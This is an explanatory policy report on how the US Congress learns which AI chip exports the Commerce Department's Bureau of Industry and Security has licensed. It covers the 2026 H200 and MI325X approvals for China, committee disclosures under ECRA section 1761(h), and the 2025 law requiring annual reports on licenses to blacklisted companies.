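# How Legislatures Find Out What Governments Have Licensed in AI and Computing Power

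## What is licensed, who decides and how a legislature can learn of it

An export license is a government's permission for a named exporter to send a controlled item to a named recipient. Governments have long used such licenses to oversee sales of weapons, nuclear equipment and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips are a recent addition. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses their export under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

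The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and BIS uses power that Congress has delegated to it. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, explains that Congress delegated this power because agencies can make quick, detailed decisions about single shipments and legislators can't. But license files are confidential, so Congress often does not know how the executive is using that power.

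### Why AI chips need a license

Training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of parallel calculation, and a few kinds of chip do nearly all of it. These chips and the computing power they supply are called "compute". American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies build the machines that chip factories need. Chinese factories cannot yet make as many advanced chips as Chinese AI companies want. Since October 2022, the US has tried to maintain that shortage because it fears that better AI would help China's military. A license is therefore required to send advanced chips to countries in Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Russia.

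The policy loosened in 2025. David Sacks, then the White House official for AI, argued that Chinese AI running on American chips was better for the United States than a Chinese industry that had learned to do without them. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip far more powerful than the H20, which the administration had agreed a few months earlier to let Nvidia sell there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule issued that January, moved applications to export such chips to China from a "presumption of denial" to "case-by-case review". Khawam estimates that the rule could allow exports of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026.

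### One application, from exporter to decision

If Nvidia wants to sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company, it files an application with BIS that lists the chip, quantity, price, buyer and end user, the organization that will use the chips and may not be the buyer. It must also show that it meets the January rule's conditions for the H200, which the law firm Pillsbury summarizes. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch, and no company based in a D:5 country or Macau may control that laboratory. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to customers in the United States. The application must also cover the customer's physical security and its checks against unauthorized remote users.

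BIS then sends the file to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions or denial. Officials can also inspect the buyer before deciding, though they seldom do. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*, the bureau made 54 such checks worldwide that year, compared with 1,786 checks after the goods had shipped. It processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, so for the great majority of buyers the government relies on documents until the goods have shipped.

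If the departments disagree, an interagency committee chaired by BIS takes up the case. A department that loses there can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, and in 2025 it took 62 on average.

A licensing decision is usually more than an approval or a denial, because BIS can attach conditions on who may use the chips, where, and what the exporter must report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed terms. These conditions may be hard to enforce inside China. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who found "significant verification challenges" because a Chinese customer can move the chips once they arrive.

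Nvidia's H200 chips come from Taiwan, but they must enter the United States for a security review before they can go to China under license. The government collects a 25 percent tariff when they enter. The senior minority members of two congressional committees described this route in a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published in November, and called the tariff an unconstitutional export tax.

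Formally, BIS decides with three other departments. In the H200 case, however, the President had announced the outcome a month before BIS changed its rule. When BIS tightened its chip controls again in November 2026, its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.) A committee that obtains a complete BIS file may still see only the last stage of a decision that others made.

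### A license is only one form of permission

An individual license covers one exporter, one set of goods and one recipient. It is also the form that the public almost never sees.

A rule changes the requirements for everyone. The January 2026 rule changed how BIS would judge applications for sales, but it did not approve any sale. BIS publishes its rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to both chambers, which can vote to overturn them. The act does not cover decisions about a single named party. Congress therefore receives the general policy automatically but learns of individual approvals only through another law or a request.

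Exporters do not need to apply for a license when a general permission covers their shipments. BIS grants some general permissions as "license exceptions", which any exporter who meets the conditions can use, and others to approved sites. Until the end of 2025, site approvals let chip-making equipment go to South Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China without individual licenses. A legislature can request very little about shipments made under a general permission, because officials never judged them individually.

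The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also write privately to one company and tell it that a certain product now needs a license. It did so in April 2025 with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing limits. The public learned of the letter because Nvidia reported it to investors. A few months later, the administration decided to allow the sales. Neither the restriction nor its reversal appeared in the published rules. BIS counts the restriction among its achievements for 2025, but the list of regulatory changes in the same document includes neither decision.

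Finally, governments make agreements with each other. BIS reports "technology partnership agreements" with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that open the way for both to buy advanced American chips under security conditions. Before any exporter applies for a license, such an agreement can settle the main question of whether to allow the sales. The licenses that follow implement the agreement.

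Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an American chip could rent time on one in another country without anyone needing a license. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows the gap. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that supplies a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure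 that BIS uses for chips. That is roughly 760 H200s. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies whose parent is American.

### No license to release a model

As of the start of December 2026, nobody in the United States needed a license to release an AI model. The closest thing to a license is the voluntary arrangement created by the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. Developers can give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners get it. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the arrangement authorizes mandatory licensing. California, New York and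 Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, but these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The November rule moved further away from licensing by deleting the export category for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which BIS had created in January 2025 and never enforced. Bills that would make testing or approval compulsory are before Congress.

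The one exception came on June 12, ten days after the executive order, when the government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). The order came in a letter from Lutnick that threatened prosecution, according to PYMNTS (*Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, 2026). Two weeks later, Lutnick let companies and agencies use Mythos again after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining limits on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

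The former State Department legal adviser Brian Egan called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). They also fit poorly with BIS's older position, described by Wiley, that a foreigner's use of software on an American server is not an export if the foreigner doesn't download it. The controls came in a private letter, like the H20 controls, and for eighteen days one company in effect needed the government's consent to serve its foreign customers.

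The White House finished the details of the voluntary arrangement in August but had still not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That may describe the practice well, but it is hard for outsiders to judge without the details, and the law still requires no permission. Licensing in AI today mainly covers chips, the machines that make them, and access to them.

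### Secret from the public, open to a committee

Two kinds of secrecy, business confidentiality and classification, cover a license file, and people often confuse them. Business-confidential information is commercial information such as the customer, price and quantity. A statute forbids officials to publish it because it could help a competitor, but nobody needs a security clearance to read it. The company itself usually claims confidentiality. Under BIS's instructions for comments on its November rule, for example, a company marks the sensitive pages, cites the legal ground for withholding them, and supplies a second version for the public.

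Officials restrict classified information because its release would damage national security, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. Members of Congress have access by virtue of their office, but their staff need clearances. One application can easily contain both a classified intelligence assessment that links the buyer to the Chinese army and a business-confidential order for 10,000 chips.

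Neither kind of secrecy automatically keeps information from the legislature. Congressional staff regularly ask for classified briefings on arms sales, as Khawam describes, and the ECRA clause that keeps license files from the public makes an exception for committees. But members who have read a file generally cannot quote it in a debate or to a newspaper, so they cannot easily win voters' support when they press the department in private.

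### Five ways to find out

Prior notification is a duty to tell the legislature before a decision takes effect. It is the only channel designed to give legislators time to object. US law requires it for large arms sales, but the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), as enacted in 2018, does not require it for chip licenses.

A legislature can learn what officials have already decided from periodic reports. ECRA requires BIS to report to Congress every year and lists the topics the report must cover. The fiscal 2025 report gives the total number of applications and the average wait, but not the number of licenses for AI chips.

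Legislators can use a committee request to get records themselves. On July 23, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand information on the enforcement of AI chip controls, as announced in the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). A request can produce much more detailed information than a yearly report, but someone must first suspect that there is something to ask for.

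Audits and inquiries examine how a decision was made. In May 2025 Commerce announced in a press release that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. In November 2025, Pillsbury recounts, Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, whether that press release was legally a rule. If it was, Commerce should have sent it to Congress. BIS did not formally repeal the regulation until November 2026, eighteen months after it had stopped applying it.

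The remaining sources are publications and leaks. The Federal Register and company filings supply some facts, and reporters supply others. In November 2026 two groups of legislators wrote to the administration, telling it to preserve its records on Nvidia's exports. One letter came from the Senate Finance Committee's senior minority member and a House counterpart, and the other from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Both cite newspaper reports for their central facts. Leaks can be very specific, but their timing depends on the source, and they seldom show whether the case in the news is typical.

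### Three tests

The success of a reporting regime depends on whether the legislature learned of a licence in time to act, whether the information was specific enough to judge the licence, and whether it changed a decision or a law.

"In time" means before the goods ship or, failing that, while officials can still revoke or tighten the permission. A chip that has reached a data center in China is very hard to get back. "Specific enough" means that a legislator can tell who gets what, how much of it, for what use and under which conditions. An average processing time provides none of these details. Information often passes one test but fails the other. The Federal Register announced the January 2026 policy promptly and in detail, but the announcement could not identify which Chinese companies would get chips.

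The third test is the hardest to apply, because influence can leave no trace. Khawam points out that under the arms-sales system the executive can quietly withdraw a proposed sale once it learns that Congress would object. No vote takes place, and outsiders may never know that a sale was proposed. Counting the votes that Congress has won would therefore understate what a good regime achieves. It is just as easy to overstate a regime's influence, since a policy may change after a committee complains but for unrelated reasons.

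## The committee's right to ask: Huawei and SMIC in 2021, Nvidia and AMD in 2026

The most detailed public figures on chip licenses have come from committee requests. The right to make these requests comes from section 1761(h) of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4820(h)), which keeps license files from the public but gives a few members of Congress access to them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has relied on this subsection at least three times to publish BIS data, in October 2021, in early 2023 and on November 19, 2026.

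### Section 1761(h), clause by clause

Paragraph (1) in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires the government to withhold from the public whatever it obtains in connection with a license application, including the application, the license, BIS's decision and "information pertaining thereto". It also covers companies' requests for advice, evidence from investigations and information obtained under international agreements. The Secretary of Commerce can make an exception by determining that a release is in the national interest.

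Paragraph (1) also blocks requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone may ask for federal records under that act, but its third exemption lets agencies withhold records that another statute protects, and paragraph (1) cites that exemption. The leading court decision, *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), concerned a similar clause in ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979. The 1979 act had expired, and presidents had kept its rules in force under emergency powers, but a federal appeals court in Washington still let Commerce withhold the license records that the Wisconsin Project, a research group, wanted. ECRA has no expiry date, so a requester today has an even weaker case.

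Under paragraph (2), nothing in the section authorizes officials to withhold information from Congress or the Government Accountability Office. Officials therefore can't cite the confidentiality clause against a committee, but the paragraph does not rule out other grounds for refusing, such as a president's claim that internal advice is privileged.

Any information obtained under the export rules "shall be made available" to a committee or subcommittee "of appropriate jurisdiction" if its chair or ranking minority member (the senior member from the smaller party) asks for it. Other members of Congress cannot use this power. The subsection does not name the qualifying committees, but the next section of the U.S. Code requires the President to give House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking advance notice of changes to the export regulations.

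The ranking member's right to ask is important because a minority party usually cannot force an agency to hand over records, since the majority controls subpoenas. Here, the ranking member's signature is enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts this, and wrote in its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that it "honors requests" from either leader. It had also given the ranking member's staff the files that the chairman had requested.

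The subsection sets no deadline for BIS to answer a request and no penalty for a slow answer. It also doesn't require BIS to update what it has supplied, so a committee that receives a summary in May must ask again to learn about June.

The test for publication is stricter. No committee, subcommittee or member may disclose information that a company submitted in confidence unless "the full committee determines" that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". A ranking member can therefore read a file without the majority's consent but cannot publish it alone, and neither can a chair or a subcommittee. The clause does not prescribe a form for the determination, but a committee normally decides by voting. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) interprets the test the same way. The Government Accountability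 Office may pass confidential license information only to Congress.

ECRA exempts BIS's licensing work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the chapter under which people ordinarily sue federal agencies over their decisions, so a competitor can seldom get a judge to review a licensing decision. Reporters can't get the file. Congress is therefore almost the only outside body that can find out why BIS approved a sale.

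### Huawei and SMIC, 2021

The first large release of license data concerned two Chinese companies on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. They were Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and phones, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker. Michael McCaul, then the committee's top Republican and in the minority, asked for the data. Commerce supplied it in May 2021, and on October 21 the committee voted to grant his request to publish it, according to the Malay Mail (2021).

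The data covered November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021, spanning the end of the first Trump administration and the start of the Biden administration. BIS approved 113 of 169 applications involving Huawei, according to Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. Freifeld and Alper's Reuters article, *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, valued those licenses at $61 billion. For SMIC, BIS approved more than nine in ten applications, granting 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* puts the total at 301 licenses worth almost $103 billion.

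On paper, Huawei and SMIC could buy more from the United States than many people outside the trade had assumed a company on the Entity List could. It was impossible to tell from the figures what had actually left the country, or whether the goods were advanced chips or office software.

BIS objected to the publication at the time, saying the numbers could "mislead industry" because they captured "an arbitrary snapshot in time" (Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021)). It gave a fuller explanation in 2023, when McCaul, by then chairman, published a second batch of data, covering license decisions from January 3 to March 31, 2022, for all Chinese companies on the list.

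The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stressed in 2023 that the value of approved licenses does not correspond to exports over the same period. A license is generally valid for four years. The exporter estimates in good faith how much it will ship in that time, and many exporters never ship the full amount. Huawei's $61 billion was therefore closer to a ceiling on several years of trade than to six months of sales. BIS added that most of the 2022 licenses covered low-technology goods, and that a listed company may appear on a license only as an intermediary. Exporters also know the published policy for each listed company and tend to apply when they expect approval, which raises the approval rate.

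These are good objections to reading too much into the totals, but one of them also means that the House Foreign Affairs Committee understated how many applications failed when it complained that BIS had denied only eight percent of licenses. BIS returns some applications "without action", for example because the exporter withdrew them or left out documents, and the committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) distinguishes these returns from denials.

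The 2023 release was bipartisan. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, McCaul thanked the ranking Democrat, Gregory Meeks, for supporting it and argued that BIS's head already had the authority to start denying more licenses. In a letter to BIS that the committee published, McCaul also used the 2021 figures to argue that the policy on Huawei denied "few, if any, licenses". The more lasting result was an August 2025 law that requires BIS to report on such licenses every year, so that a committee no longer has to ask. Akin Gump points out that committees could already have requested all the information the law gives them.

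### The January 2026 rule

The 2026 release concerned licenses that BIS would probably have refused a year earlier. The January rule moved Nvidia's H200 and its AMD equivalent, the MI325X, from a "presumption of denial", under which the applicant has to persuade officials not to refuse, to "case-by-case review", which doesn't start from refusal. More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, stayed off limits.

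Besides the laboratory test and the volume limit, the rule relies on what Khawam describes as a system of certifications. The exporter attests, among other things, that its Chinese customer screens its own customers well enough to keep the Chinese military from using the chips. BIS can question these statements, but the evidence comes mostly from the seller and the buyer. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be both permissive and enforceable, and that the United States should stop these sales altogether.

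Some legislators had asked questions before the rule came out. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in December 2025 and requested a briefing by January 15, according to MLex's *Chair of US select committee on China sends letter raising concerns* (2025). ECRA requires advance notice of rule changes, with an explanation of their purpose, so the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would have learned what BIS intended to allow, but not who had applied. Nvidia had applied on December 19, weeks before the rule existed, for permission to send 445,000 H200s to a single customer, Tencent.

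### What the committee published on November 19, 2026

That application is among the records that the committee released under its Republican chairman, Brian Mast. They include a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, covering H200s and MI325Xs from December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 of these chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868, across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). That leaves roughly 300,000 for AMD.

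The committee highlighted four buyers, all on the Pentagon's current list of companies it says work with the Chinese military. The list matters because the January rule was supposed to keep the chips from military users. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, also covers how much some of them had requested and when the Pentagon added each to the list.

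| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list at approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 445,000 in one application | 150,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 950,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | No |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | No |
| All other buyers | about 2 million | about 608,000 | Varies or unreported |

In the Tencent row, the application for 445,000 chips is hard to reconcile with ServerNews's report that BIS approved Tencent's request in full. Nvidia may have withdrawn that application and filed a smaller one, but the published accounts don't establish whether it did. If so, the total of 3.4 million requested chips may count some of the same demand twice.

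The dates partly weaken the committee's charge. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list in February 2026, withdrew that version, and added them again in June. When BIS approved their licenses, only Tencent was formally listed. But BIS makes these decisions together with the Defense Department, and by February the department had evidently concluded that the other three belonged on the list. A committee could reasonably ask whether anyone raised that conclusion in the review.

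The records also name intermediaries, three of which appear on several Nvidia applications: Maginfra of Beijing, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems. The committee's summary mentions public reports about the risk that these firms would divert chips. Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and links to companies under national security sanctions, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Neither company replied to CNBC's request for comment.

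Mast's wording was conditional ("If BIS approved the sale"), and an application that names a firm does not prove that BIS approved a sale to it. There is separate evidence of approval for Maginfra. *US Approves H200 Chip Sales to Chinese Firms as Senate Advances Bill* (Nair, 2026) cites a July Reuters report that the government had cleared Maginfra to buy H200s.

According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Applicants have an obvious reason to say so, and a rating that never varies can't help officials tell a risky buyer from a safe one. The ratings may be the most useful detail for judging the review itself, and Congress could not have learned of them from a yearly total.

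Mast called the release the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history. That is probably right, although the act dates only from 2018. The 2021 data gave dollar totals for two companies, while the 2026 data gives the number of chips, which lets a reader estimate computing power. Tencent's approval, for example, was for almost two hundred times the threshold in BIS's November rule on remote access.

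### Did the committee vote?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says the chairman used "his authorities" under ECRA. It does not mention a vote, and neither does the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But Inquisitr reports that committee members voted that Thursday to release the documents because they believed withholding them would be against the national interest.

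The committee probably voted to release the data in 2026. Section 1761(h) lets a chair request files but not publish confidential ones, so Mast would have broken the law that the press release cites if he had released the data on his own authority. The committee also voted in 2021, and in 2023 McCaul described the release as "our committee's decision". Press offices often credit a chairman with a committee's actions. Still, the only direct evidence of a vote in 2026 is one news report, and the committee could have removed the doubt by publishing its determination along with the data.

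The clause lets a committee publish only what companies submit in confidence. It does not mention classified information, so a committee could not use it to release an intelligence report about a buyer, even if that report were the reason for denying a license.

### Approved, shipped and "very few"

Congress had heard about these sales before November, but mostly about how many chips had been delivered. In May, Reuters reported that the government had cleared about ten companies to buy H200s and that none had arrived. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place", and described "a very small quantity of chips". According to Nair's report, he also called the shipments "trivial". According to Legis1, his testimony was the first official confirmation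 that any H200s had gone to China.

Kessler's statement and the committee's figures can both be true. The licenses BIS had approved by May 11 are marked "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's Reuters story says that several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia's accounts suggest a higher total, with $2.4 billion in H200 and related sales to China in its latest quarter. At Nair's price of about $27,000 a chip, that would be nearly 90,000 chips, about 15 percent of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia by May. ServerNews puts these sales at 2.2 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, up from 1 percent in the previous quarter, which ended in late July. Shipments were therefore probably in the low tens of thousands when Kessler testified.

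The testimony seems to have been accurate, but it described deliveries, which mattered less than approvals. Two months before the hearing, BIS had a count of its approvals, which was close to 880,000. Deliveries were low for reasons that BIS did not control. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead told CNBC that Beijing had not authorized imports, and Nvidia later decided to stop shipping. Beijing or Nvidia could have changed course while the licenses remained valid. A legislator who heard only "very few" could not have known how much trade the government had already permitted.

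Approvals can also be mistaken for deliveries. McGuire, responding to the release, said that over 30 percent of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies that the Pentagon lists. The four companies' 272,000 chips are 31 percent of the chips approved. Nobody has published a breakdown of deliveries by buyer.

Sales of 880,000 chips are small for Nvidia but large compared with China's own production, which is the better comparison because the policy's original purpose was to keep China short of compute. Stacy Rasgon, who covers chip companies at the investment firm Bernstein, told CNBC that the approvals were "not that many" and that BIS had apparently approved about one chip in four. But within six months BIS had approved almost as many chips as Khawam thought the January rule could allow, which was about twice China's likely output for the year. The match with Khawam's figure may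 be a coincidence, since that figure is an estimate and the rule sets a separate limit for each chip.

### The replies, and the case for keeping the files closed

Commerce defended the approvals by pointing to the published rule, which it said imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, and that several agencies take part in each decision. The point about denials is fair, since the record also includes 2.6 million chips without approval. By May 11, BIS may have denied some of the applications for those chips, returned others and left the rest pending.

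Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" after a review of more than half a year, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said it complies with US export controls. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD did not immediately respond to Reuters. Criticism of the approvals came from both parties. Meeks, still the ranking Democrat, said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

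No one argues directly in these replies that the committee should have kept the records secret, but there is a case for secrecy. Exporters have to tell BIS who their customers are and how much each one wants. AMD can now read about Nvidia's largest Chinese orders, and so can Huawei, which competes with both. Companies that expect publication may write vaguer applications, giving BIS's reviewers less to work from. Publication may also cost shareholders money. On the day of the release, AMD's shares fell 7.7 percent and Nvidia's fell 3.3 percent, although the Nasdaq also fell 2.2 percent and other bad news about Nvidia was circulating.

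BIS's 2021 complaint that the figures mislead also has some merit, as McGuire's mistake shows, but it is a better argument for publishing more figures than for publishing none. If BIS published the number of chips shipped beside the number approved, few readers would confuse the two. Kessler described the shipments in July, so the bureau must have some count of them.

The commercial objection is stronger for live orders than for old ones, and the November data was six months old. The delay gave the companies some protection but deprived Congress of most of the benefit of publication. Commerce had issued its rule on remote access three days before the release, and Nvidia had already stopped shipping. Press reports linking its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, to an alleged Chinese spy had increased the pressure for a tougher policy, and the Senate Banking Committee's chairman had announced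 the day before the release that Huang and Lutnick would testify. The release may still help supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require notice before BIS approves such licenses. But publication would have been most useful in May, when BIS had approved the chips and, by its own record, none had shipped.

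## The yearly report on licenses to blacklisted companies

The House Foreign Affairs Committee could publish chip data in November 2026 only because it had asked BIS for the records. Congress had already tried to reduce the need for such requests. U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on August 19, 2025 as Public Law 119-34, requires the Commerce Department to report to two committees every year on license applications for certain blacklisted companies. Those reports would probably have left out the largest sales in the November release, because the buyers were on a blacklist that the law does not cover.

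### The 2023 review of BIS

The law grew out of a dispute over records. In January 2023 Michael McCaul, the committee's new chairman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that BIS had "failed to uphold its legal obligation to produce requested documents and information", according to C4ISRNET's *GOP pushes tougher China dual use sanctions, cites lax enforcement* (2023). The 90-day review of the bureau that McCaul announced took almost eleven months. It was published on December 7, 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* (2023) gives its length as 61 pages.

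According to the review, BIS approved nearly all licenses for controlled technology going to China and often ignored the other departments that review applications, partly because it sits inside a department that exists to promote trade. The main recommendations, as summarized in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), were that officials should assume China's military will get any militarily useful item sent to China, and that BIS should refuse licenses for all items it controls for national security reasons. The review also called BIS understaffed and proposed letting it charge fees for licenses.

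The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended its record several times. The *BIS Statement to Accompany HFAC Data Disclosure* (2023), published that March, pointed out that earlier administrations had set the policies for some well-known companies, and that those policies did not simply presume that a license would be denied. In July 2024, BIS published a summary of six years of licensing data (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). It argued that an American ban may achieve little and could weaken American industry when a comparable product is available abroad.

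Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, proposed a regular report to Congress in a separate bill, with McCaul as a cosponsor. The committee's highlighted recommendations had not included one. The committee approved the bill 43 to 0, and the House passed it in September 2024, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Jackson tried again in 2025 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The House passed the new bill by voice vote on May 5, and the Senate passed it unanimously on July 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act* (2025).

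### What changed between the two bills

Jackson told the House in May 2025 that the bill differed from the previous year's only in "some helpful technical assistance provided by the new administration", but the two texts differ a good deal. The version in the Congressional Record (2024) required a report every 90 days on companies on either of two BIS blacklists, wherever they were. The report had to cover enforcement actions and name both the subsidiary that applied and its parent company. The version in the Congressional Record (2025), which became law, requires a report once a year and only on blacklisted companies in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Jackson did not say which of these changes the administration had suggested.

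The longer interval matters less than it seems to, because it raises the committees' average wait only from four and a half months to about six. Each 90-day report would have covered the 90 days before the previous 90-day period, so its information would have been between three and six months old. Under the law the information can be up to a year old, which is twice the maximum under 90-day reports and plenty of time to ship a large order of chips.

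### What BIS must report

For every application that the law covers, the report must give:

- the name of the company that applied;
- a brief description of the item, including its export classification number and the reason BIS controls it, if it has them;
- the name and location of the end user;
- an estimate of the value;
- the decision; and
- the date of the application.

The report must also give the date, place and result of any end-use checks, in which officials verify who has the goods and how they are using them. It must include overall statistics on the applications as well.

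This is more than Congress had ever received automatically, but the law does not require the chip counts, intermediaries' names and diversion-risk ratings that appeared in the November 2026 release. A committee could estimate the number of chips from the value if the description named the model, but it could not work out from the report who had handled the order between Nvidia and the buyer. BIS also doesn't have to list the conditions on a license or the date of its decision, so the committees can't calculate how long an application took.

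Only the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee receive the report. Everything in it except the overall statistics is as confidential as a license file, and the same test applies before a committee can publish it. The law does not require BIS to publish the statistics, but it does not make them confidential either, so a reporter could probably obtain them with a Freedom of Information Act request.

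BIS must also leave out anything that "may jeopardize an ongoing investigation". That is reasonable, since a leak could warn a smuggler. But BIS decides what qualifies, and the law does not require it to tell the committees that it has left something out or to supply the information once the case is over. The applications investigators are examining are likely to be among those a committee would most want to see.

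The whole reporting duty is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", a phrase that was not in the 2024 bill. BIS could therefore argue that it lacked the money to compile the report. Kathy Manning, a North Carolina Democrat, warned the House in 2024 that the bureau's computer system was more than 15 years old and that gathering license data for Congress often meant "painstaking manual review".

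### A large buyer that the law misses

The law applies to a "covered entity", meaning one in a D:5 country that is on either the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a separate list of foreign companies that BIS considers military users.

For example, BIS approved 75,000 chips, worth roughly $2 billion, for Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies. Alibaba meets the first condition because it is in China, but it appears to be on neither BIS list, so it fails the second. The House Foreign Affairs Committee described it as being on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, and would have had good reason to mention the Entity List if Alibaba had been on it. BIS also added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the end of June 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

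The yearly report would therefore not include Alibaba's license or count it in its statistics, which cover the same applications as the individual entries. It also would not mention an inspection of Alibaba's data centers. But if Huawei had applied for permission to receive a few thousand dollars' worth of office software, that application would have its own entry.

The Senate's version of the bill would have covered Alibaba because, according to LexBlog's *Improving Export Control Transparency Act Introduced to Increase Transparency* (2025), a company had to meet only one of the conditions.

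| Buyer | House bill, 2024 | Senate bill, 2025 | Law, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, in China and on the Entity List | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Company on the Entity List, in a country without an arms embargo | Reported | Reported | Not reported |
| Unlisted subsidiary in China of a listed company | Not reported | Reported | Not reported |
| Alibaba, in China and on neither list | Not reported | Reported | Not reported |

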